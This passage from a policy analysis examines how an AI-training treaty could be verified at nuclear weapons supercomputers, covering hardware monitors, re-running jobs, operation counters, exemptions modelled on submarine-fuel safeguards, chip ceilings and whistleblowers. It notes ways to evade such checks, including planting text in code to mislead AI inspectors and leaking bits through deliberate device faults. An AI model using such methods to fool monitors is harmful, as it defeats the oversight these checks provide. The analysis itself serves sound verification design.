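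Network taps could be added to existing chips, and a separate computer could confidentially check whether the traffic matched the declared job. Baker and colleagues give the example of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, in which a tamper-resistant case encloses the AI chip and a second processor. The second processor monitors what enters and leaves the chip and can block work that breaks an agreed rule. Its designers want it to be simple and open enough for both sides to examine. A weapons laboratory would probably accept a processor that only monitored, but not one that could stop a warhead simulation.

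Baker and colleagues have the same doubts about this hardware as about power sensors. Their methods are also meant for training that uses thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on El Capitan would fit that description, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not, because it takes only 16 hours.

A newer design tries to do without any chip that both sides trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the fact that nuclear researchers failed, over three decades, to build mutually trusted electronics beyond very simple chips. In Cankaya's system, simple taps turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from data, which changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The inspecting party receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data.

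Later the inspecting party picks some hashes at random, and the host must take the matching data into a guarded room in its own facility. The room contains at least three isolated computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party. The computers all process the data, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match. The only parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as glass splitters that send the same light signal down two fibres. Both sides can check these under a microscope.

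| Proposal | Where it checks | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features | Inside the chip | Some in commercial use, but not secure enough between rival states |
| Network taps | On links between chips | Ordinary taps on sale; secure treaty versions not yet proven |
| FlexHEG | In a sealed case around the chip | Design and early research |
| Cankaya's system | On network links and in a guarded room | Working draft; some components tested separately |

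Cankaya would normally put the taps where data enters and leaves a group of chips, because traffic inside the group is much heavier. This suits a company that answers customers' questions all day, but it would be less useful at a weapons laboratory, where a host could load the training data once, train for two months and keep the trained model in the computer hall. Detecting this training would require taps between the chips, which Cankaya considers more expensive and perhaps practical only with random sampling.

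### Re-running declared jobs

Several of these proposals depend on repeating some of the host's work. For AI training, the host regularly saves the model's parameters and gives the inspecting party hashes of each saved copy, the program and the data. The inspecting party later chooses a stretch of training between two saved copies. A computer it trusts starts from the earlier copy, repeats the training and checks whether the result matches the later one. Because the host hands over the hashes in advance, it cannot fabricate different records afterwards.

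The repetition has to be almost exact, which is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Cankaya argues that a second computer can reproduce the rounding if the host records details such as the chip type, the software version and how it divided the work.

Inspectors would not have to repeat much. If El Capitan spent a share p of the year on prohibited training, and they checked n randomly chosen moments of chip time, their chance of finding some of it would be:

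1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 95 per cent chance of detecting a training run would require about 15 checks for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 160 for 10²⁵ and 1,600 for 10²⁴. Even 1,600 might be manageable in an automated system. But the calculation assumes that every check gives a correct answer, including checks of weapons simulations.

To repeat a weapons simulation, a computer needs the source code, the warhead design and the contents of memory at the chosen moment, all of which are secret. Inspectors would trust only a computer they built or control, and the host would refuse to send these secrets to such a computer. Ordinary re-running therefore fails at a weapons laboratory, but there are three possible ways to fix this.

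**Re-running only the declared AI jobs.** The host would submit its fine-tuning and small scientific models for checking, but not its simulations. This would help confirm that permitted AI work was as small as the host claimed, but it would not detect a training run declared as a simulation. If simulations took up 95 per cent of El Capitan's year, that time would be enough for five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

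**Re-running inside the host's facility.** Cankaya's guarded room would keep the weapons code on the host's premises, and the host could shred the computers afterwards. But a computer supplied by the inspecting party would still read the code and the warhead design, and Cankaya accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter in such a room. At Livermore, for example, American security officials would have to be convinced that a Chinese-supplied computer could process a warhead design without revealing anything to Beijing except that the check had passed.

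If the computers disagreed, the parties would also have trouble finding out why. At a commercial site, they could agree to disclose more and more data until they identified a fault or a violation, but at a weapons laboratory they would quickly reach data that the host could never disclose.

Even a successful re-run would show only that the declared program had produced the declared result, not whether the program was a weapons code. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors, which would read the evidence in the room and return a short verdict. One such design can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An AI model could perhaps read a weapons code and decide whether it trained a neural network, but the host, who wrote the code, could plant text in it to mislead the model.

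Measuring how fully weapons simulations used the chips would leave a lot of room for hidden training. A simulation that kept the chips completely busy would rule out training a model at the same time, but physics simulations often leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused while they wait for data.

Counting operations would be more useful. A counter could add up all arithmetic, at every precision, except in the AI jobs that inspectors had checked by re-running them. If the total for a period were below the threshold, no hidden training run could have exceeded the threshold in that period, so the device would not need to recognise which programs were training.

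Whether an honest host would pass depends on how much arithmetic its simulations perform. The table covers the case where El Capitan runs these simulations all year. The lowest speed in the table is the machine's result on HPCG, a benchmark that resembles many physics simulations more closely than the main TOP500 test does.

| Average speed of simulations | Operations in a year | Below 10²⁴? | Below 10²⁵? | Below 10²⁶? |
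|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCG speed, 0.6% of 64-bit peak | 5.5 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10% of 64-bit peak | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | Yes |
| 100% of 64-bit peak | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Yes |

At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a year of honest simulation on El Capitan would pass in every row of the table, and a host that used that much compute to train a model would necessarily fail. At 10²⁴ FLOP, an honest host could easily fail too, so the counter would have to treat 64-bit and low-precision arithmetic separately. Doing so would catch ordinary 16-bit training but miss a slower 64-bit run, which El Capitan could complete in five to eleven days.

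The method will work less well on newer machines that use low-precision circuits to imitate 64-bit arithmetic, because one 64-bit multiplication can count as dozens of low-precision ones. An honest laboratory might then exceed even 10²⁶. The parties would also have to trust the counters. The host controls the counters in El Capitan's chips, and no one has shown that a rival could rely on them. Still, a counter is much simpler to examine than an AI inspector or a computer that can re-run a weapons code.

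### Fixed warheads and changing programs

Most warhead checks confirm that something is present. A warhead also stays the same while inspectors measure it, so they can repeat a doubtful measurement from another angle. On a supercomputer, inspectors want to confirm that none of the thousands of jobs run over a year was prohibited training, and they cannot go back and measure a period when the monitoring device was disconnected.

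A template for software would have to be a version of the weapons code that inspectors believed to be genuine. The host could register its hash, and the device could check that nothing else had run. But *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that every template measurement depends on the template being authentic. Inspectors have some reason to trust a warhead taken from a missile in service, because a state would be reluctant to keep a fake there, but they have no comparable reason to trust a file labelled "weapons code". The laboratories also change their codes, so each version would need a new template. Even if the hash matched, a general-purpose program could do very different work with different input files.

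Computers are easier to check than warheads in one respect, because inspectors can force them into a known state. Cankaya describes how to fill all of a machine's memory with random numbers and then demand some of them back at short notice. If the machine returns the right numbers quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden program. This could confirm that a machine was empty when it passed from secret to open use, but the host might have copied a model to a disk elsewhere.

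Research on warheads is also moving towards records that cover a long period. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each warhead a cryptographic identity and tracking it through its working life, with few direct measurements. The inspecting party would look for inconsistencies between these records and data from the equipment that moves and stores warheads. Such tracking is closer than a single measurement to an account of a supercomputer's use over a year. It also shares a weakness with such an account, because a warhead that never entered the records would be as hard to find as an undeclared chip.

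### What repeated answers give away

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. If inspectors already expect the answer to be "no run above the threshold", they learn almost nothing from it, just as they learn nothing from the blank image that a genuine warhead produces. Checks risk revealing secrets when the answers vary or when the inspecting party can choose the questions.

Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility among a million. An inspecting party that could ask whether a job had used more than 2,000 terabytes of memory, then more than 3,000, would soon know the size of the simulation. The host would therefore want the question never to change. For commercial AI, Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to change the question, so that they can examine old records with new software whenever they suspect a new kind of cheating. Daley's requirement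 that evidence be separable from secrets is much easier to meet with a single fixed question.

A fixed question can still reveal information about the laboratories' work if the true total is close to the limit. Suppose that the counter reported every month whether El Capitan had performed more than 10²⁵ operations so far that year, and that its simulations usually passed that limit in November. If they passed it in August one year, a rival would know that the laboratories had been unusually busy. With a limit of 10²⁶, the answer would be the same every month and would reveal nothing about the pace of the work.

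A malicious device could also leak information through deliberate faults. Cankaya warns that each fault can leak one bit, or more if the device uses its timing to encode information, and suggests that the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate. With monthly reports and one permitted fault a year, a device could choose among 13 patterns, which would convey less than four bits. With hourly reports and ten permitted faults a year, it could send about 110 bits. That is far too little to describe the shape of a warhead, but close to the length of a typical encryption key.

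The host would be safest if the device gave only one yes-or-no answer a year. But El Capitan can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 67 days, so a government could use a prohibited model for almost ten months before the device reported it. With monthly reports, the longest wait would be about a month. Even if a rival completely controlled the device's answers, the twelve answers could reveal at most 12 bits a year, fewer than the 16 bits a computer normally uses to store two letters.

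## Exempting weapons supercomputers, with or without a size limit

If no monitoring device ever satisfies both sides, the fourth premise holds and foreign inspectors stay out of the weapons laboratories. Governments could still sign an agreement on AI training, but they would have to decide how to treat the supercomputers that nobody could check.

### From full exemption to shutdown

The simplest option is to leave weapons supercomputers out of the agreement. The parties could also exempt them only up to a maximum number of chips per state. A third option is lighter inspection, in which the machines stay under the agreement but inspectors accept less evidence than they would get at a commercial site. Finally, the parties could require owners to switch off any machine they cannot show to be compliant. The table applies these arrangements to El Capitan at 40 per cent utilisation.

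| Arrangement | What the host must show | Training it could hide in a year | Loss to weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| Ceiling of 8,000 H100-equivalents | How many chips are closed | Just under 10²⁶ FLOP | More than four fifths of the machine |
| Lighter inspection | Chip count, cables and hourly power | Whatever the readings cannot exclude | Small |
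| Shutdown | That the machine is off | None | The whole machine |

With a full exemption, El Capitan could complete five training runs a year at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The government could also build a much larger machine, assign it to the weapons programme and exempt it too.

### The draft agreement's rule for sensitive sites

Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres, even those that have nothing to do with AI. Their draft agreement does not exempt these sites. Under Article VII, the agreement's technical body would choose monitoring methods for each site based on how likely it is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might get more automated checks, fewer visits by foreign inspectors and stricter security during those visits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge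 that other parties might find such differences unfair.

If the technical body decides that these methods cannot give it sufficient assurance about some AI hardware, Article VII requires the owner to switch the hardware off and inspectors or approved devices to keep confirming that it is off. The article makes no exception for sensitive sites, so a weapons laboratory could negotiate over how inspectors reached their conclusion but would have to meet the same standard as everyone else. If the fourth premise is true, the draft as written would require the United States to switch off El Capitan.

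A shutdown would be easy to verify, since an hourly power reading would be enough, but very hard for a nuclear-armed state to accept. It would not immediately affect whether American warheads work, and the laboratories could do some of their assessments on older machines without GPUs if inspectors allowed it. But designers would gradually become less certain about ageing warheads and would struggle to finish new ones such as the W93 without large simulations.

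The rule would also give rivals a reason to reject each other's evidence. A Chinese official on the technical body could slow the American weapons programme by finding the evidence about El Capitan insufficient, whether or not he suspected any AI training. The draft also mentions hardware that would let its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, disable chips remotely. An American government is unlikely to install such hardware on a computer that supports its nuclear deterrent, and China would presumably refuse for the same reason.

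The parties might avoid a confrontation by declaring weak evidence sufficient. That would in effect exempt weapons supercomputers of any size, and the public would not know. An explicit exemption would at least let the parties negotiate its limits.

### Submarine fuel

Nuclear safeguards already contain an explicit exemption for a secret military activity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons but lets them power warships with nuclear reactors. These states sign inspection agreements modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), also called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 14 of that document lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection while using it for a military purpose other than explosives.

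The state must tell the agency about the activity and promise not to make weapons from the material. It must keep the agency informed of the quantity and composition of all the material it has withdrawn. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency must agree to the timing and reporting, but it doesn't approve the military activity or learn its secrets.

No state has yet concluded such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Three are in talks:

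- **Australia** plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. In June 2026 it was still discussing with the agency how to account for material at the new facilities, as the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026) records. Inspectors have meanwhile visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples. Britain and the United States cannot deliver any nuclear material until the arrangement is in place, according to another statement from the Australian Embassy in Vienna.
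- **Brazil** is negotiating under Article 13 of its own safeguards agreement, which provides for special procedures for naval fuel. InDepthNews describes these talks as confidential.
- **South Korea** held its first technical meeting with the agency in October 2026 and plans further talks in 2027. It wants to make the fuel itself from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent.

Tariq Rauf (2023), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, writes of a "loop hole" and observes that no navy using highly enriched uranium will let inspectors near its fleet. PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021) reported the director general's warning that AUKUS could set a precedent for other states to pursue nuclear submarines. South Korea's programme gives that warning some support, although Seoul had its own military reasons for wanting submarines.

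In November 2026 China's ambassador told the IAEA's board that all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. Britain had defended the Australian talks in similar terms two months earlier. The FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) argued that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the agency could still do its job. Both sides have a stake, since China would face these submarines at sea and the AUKUS partners want to build them.

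A similar rule for AI would require a host to declare how many chips it was withdrawing, of what type and for how long, and to promise not to train a prohibited model on them. That promise would be harder to check afterwards than one about submarine uranium, which has to come out again, so the agency can compare what returns with what left. Chips would return from a weapons laboratory with no record of what they had computed, and the host could have copied a model elsewhere. The chips might also never return, because the laboratory would probably shred them, as Livermore did with Sierra's.

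### The American national security exclusion

The United States has a broader exemption. In 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear states of the European Community objected to a draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that required only states without nuclear weapons to open their peaceful nuclear industries to inspection. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation traces the American safeguards agreement, in force since 1980, to that dispute. The United States volunteered for inspections that the treaty did not require of it, and in 2009 it also brought an Additional Protocol into force.

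Both documents exclude activities of "direct national security significance" to the United States. The protocol also excludes places and information associated with those activities. The United States decides for itself what qualifies. It must declare the civilian nuclear activities that the protocol covers, but it does not have to list what it has excluded. By comparison, a state that uses paragraph 14 must at least report how much material it has withdrawn.

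A critic can object that inspectors see only what the American government has already decided it can show. The usual defence is that this does no harm, because the treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons and so inspectors have no secret American bomb programme to look for. On this view, the inspections mainly reassure other countries that their industries carry no unfair burden.

That defence would not work for AI training. An agreement would restrict the United States and China more than anyone else, because they train the most powerful models. If each could exclude whatever it considered important to national security, it could exclude the activity that the other wanted to prevent. An AI agreement that borrowed from nuclear safeguards would therefore do better to start from paragraph 14 and add a limit on quantity, which that paragraph lacks.

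### The case for equal ceilings

A ceiling would give each nuclear-armed state the same allowance of closed computing capacity. The earlier calculation of safe sizes gives about 8,000 H100-equivalents for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the parties might choose 3,200 to allow for faster 8-bit training. The allowance would cover all of a state's closed machines together, and any capacity above it would be open to inspection or switched off.

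Inspectors would need to know only how many chips were closed to inspection, not what they computed. The host could prove the number when it installed the machine, before loading any secrets, and would report changes after that. The draft agreement already requires states to register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of their AI chips and to update the register every 90 days. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates such hardware inventories as hard to introduce at present because no international body can demand them. An agreement would create that body, which could keep the inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations.

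Giving notice of upgrades would be a small concession for the American laboratories, because the Department of Energy announced the Mission supercomputer about two years ahead without any treaty. China is more secretive, so it would be conceding more.

Equal ceilings would also spare the parties an argument about how much computing each one needs. If ceilings depended on the size of an arsenal, each state would have a reason to exaggerate its simulation work, and nobody could check the claim without seeing the secret jobs. Unequal limits can cause resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan fewer large warships than Britain or the United States, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

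All this depends on a high threshold. At a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling would be 80 H100-equivalents for the whole country, which would be close to a shutdown for the weapons laboratories.

### Mission under a ceiling

Mission is a good test because Los Alamos has not yet received it. If each of its Rubin chips counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, a ceiling of 8,000 H100-equivalents would allow at most 3,200 chips. Their ordinary 64-bit speed would total about 106 petaflops, compared with about 500 for El Capitan's chips under the same ceiling.

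The ceiling would reduce simulation speed far more on Los Alamos's Mission than on Livermore's El Capitan, because so much of a Rubin chip is devoted to AI arithmetic. Emulation could recover some of the difference.

The other closed machines would also use part of the allowance. Venado and Lynx together account for roughly 2,760 H100-equivalents. If both stayed closed, Mission could have about 2,100 chips, giving it a little over half of Sierra's 64-bit speed, and no part of El Capitan could stay closed. A ceiling of this size would force the United States to redesign its whole weapons computing programme. The United States might prefer to buy chips with fast 64-bit arithmetic and little AI capacity, which would also suit the inspecting party.

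### Smaller arsenals and states with none

The same ceiling would leave most other nuclear-armed states room to expand. France could triple the part of its EXA1 supercomputer that suits AI, which has about 2,700 H100-equivalents. India, Pakistan and North Korea would each gain the right to a closed machine they may never have planned. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and could hardly claim the exemption without giving up that position. Many governments would object to a treaty that treated North Korea as a legitimate nuclear power.

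Allies could combine their allowances. Two states with 8,000 H100-equivalents each could together complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. If all nine nuclear-armed states used their full allowance, they would have 72,000 uninspected H100-equivalents in total. The agreement would need a rule against joint training on exempt machines, but inspectors could not verify compliance inside the halls.

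Under the draft, a country without nuclear weapons would get no allowance. It would have to open any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, while a nuclear-armed state could keep 500 times as much computing power closed. Japan and Germany also have military secrets, and they could fairly ask why warhead simulations deserve more protection than submarine designs. Their governments raised a similar objection in 1967, but the privilege would be larger this time because a closed AI computer might be useful for much more than maintaining warheads.

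Giving every state an allowance would remove that complaint but create a bigger problem, because a hundred states with 8,000 H100-equivalents each would have 800,000 uninspected H100-equivalents in total, almost as many as OpenAI's Abilene site has. More governments might accept a much smaller allowance for all military computing, but the weapons laboratories would then lose nearly all their closed capacity.

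### Other secret work and new chips

An exempt hall would attract other secret projects. An intelligence agency that wanted to train a model for breaking into foreign networks would have to declare it at a commercial site but not at Livermore. The laboratories have had such customers before, including the users of Sandia's Dark Storm. The weapons designers might not welcome other agencies, particularly under a size limit, because every chip given to another agency would be one fewer for simulation. Under a full exemption, the government could buy more chips for everyone.

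A ceiling would also need regular revision. If it counted chips, it would allow more computing power with each new generation. A state that replaced 8,000 chips like El Capitan's with 8,000 Rubin chips would have at least 20,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under five months. Counting H100-equivalents would fix this, but the parties would have to agree on a conversion for each new chip and on which numerical precision to use for the comparison.

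Better algorithms are a harder problem. If the parties lowered the training threshold by two thirds each year to keep up, the ceiling would have to fall with it, from 8,000 H100-equivalents to about 300 after three years, leaving weapons designers with much less computing power each year. If the parties held the ceiling steady, the models that a host could train in secret would keep improving. The draft's restrictions on research would slow this improvement if they worked, so a fixed ceiling makes most sense in an agreement that also limits research on algorithms, but such an agreement would be harder to negotiate.

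### Chip purchases and satellite images

Under any exemption, the parties would still collect evidence from outside the laboratory, and chip purchases would be the most useful kind. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the laboratory's loading bay and notice if a host bought more than its ceiling allowed. This would work better for American machines than for Chinese ones, since China is developing its own supply chain and its weapons academy has bought chips through resellers.

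A host could exceed a size limit by reporting working chips as broken and keeping them alongside their replacements. If chips failed as often as they did in Meta's Llama 3 training, a machine with 8,000 of them would need about 500 replacements a year. False reports at that rate could put the host 6 per cent over its ceiling in the first year and further over in each later year. To prevent this, the draft counts a broken chip as functional until inspectors certify its destruction. A weapons laboratory could follow this rule without revealing anything about a warhead.

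Satellites would catch only large violations. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about one with 1,000. At a known laboratory, analysts would have to notice extra cooling or a new power line. Another 8,000 H100-equivalents would draw six or seven megawatts, and Livermore has already installed supplies for 85 megawatts. Chip records and satellites can help enforce a ceiling, but they can't detect prohibited training on chips the laboratory already has.

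### Evidence from people

People who know about a training run could reveal it, even if nobody outside could measure it. Specialists' movements are sometimes a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Frontier AI also depends on a small group of specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred essential to the most advanced models, and propose that the parties monitor where such people work.

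If thirty famous AI specialists moved to Los Alamos in one year, China would notice. But the American laboratories openly hire AI researchers for permitted work, so the move would have an innocent explanation. A state repeating a well-known training method might not need famous specialists.

Interviews and whistleblowers could provide more direct evidence. Baker and colleagues consider both relatively simple to arrange because neither requires new technology, but they question how well they would work. Interviews depend on whether participants can lie without being caught, and whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Weapons laboratories choose staff partly for their loyalty, investigate their backgrounds and divide secret work so that few employees know all of it.

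If 100 people know about a prohibited run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If strict secrecy laws and careful selection reduced each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of any report would fall to about 10 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation ignores how colleagues influence one another, but it seems plausible that staff at a weapons laboratory would be a tenth as willing to talk as staff at a commercial company.

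An employee who reported a training run would face severe legal risk. In the United States, a person who passes Restricted Data to a foreign country in order to help it can go to prison for life. Reporting only that the laboratory had trained a model of a certain size might not reveal any Restricted Data, but the government could classify the training run itself, and other laws protect classified defence information. Few employees would want to risk prosecution. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

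Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers from prosecution, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and have states offer them asylum. These protections might persuade people at a commercial AI company to come forward, but at Livermore they would also let China lawfully shelter an American weapons designer who knew how the warheads worked and claimed to have seen a prohibited training run. The United States would almost certainly demand an exception for people with nuclear clearances.

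Cleared employees could instead report to an American inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside a government department and could tell the treaty body whether a violation had occurred. This would protect the weapons secrets, but China would have to trust an official appointed by the government under suspicion. For interviews, the host might similarly authorise its staff in advance to answer one fixed question, such as whether they knew of any training run above the threshold. Lying would be risky for the employee only if the inspecting party had another way to discover the truth.

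Foreign intelligence services might provide a tip about a training run, since they already try to recruit people at weapons laboratories and read their communications. In Baker's account of nuclear inspections, national agencies often supplied the tips that led inspectors to suspicious sites. A tip about a training run at Livermore would be harder to use, because China might not be able to show its evidence without exposing a spy, and other governments would hesitate to accept the word of a U.S. rival.

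The usual next step would be to send inspectors, but the draft allows a challenge inspection only by consensus of the Executive Council. The United States and China would both sit on that council, so either could block an inspection of its own weapons laboratory unless the parties changed the rule.
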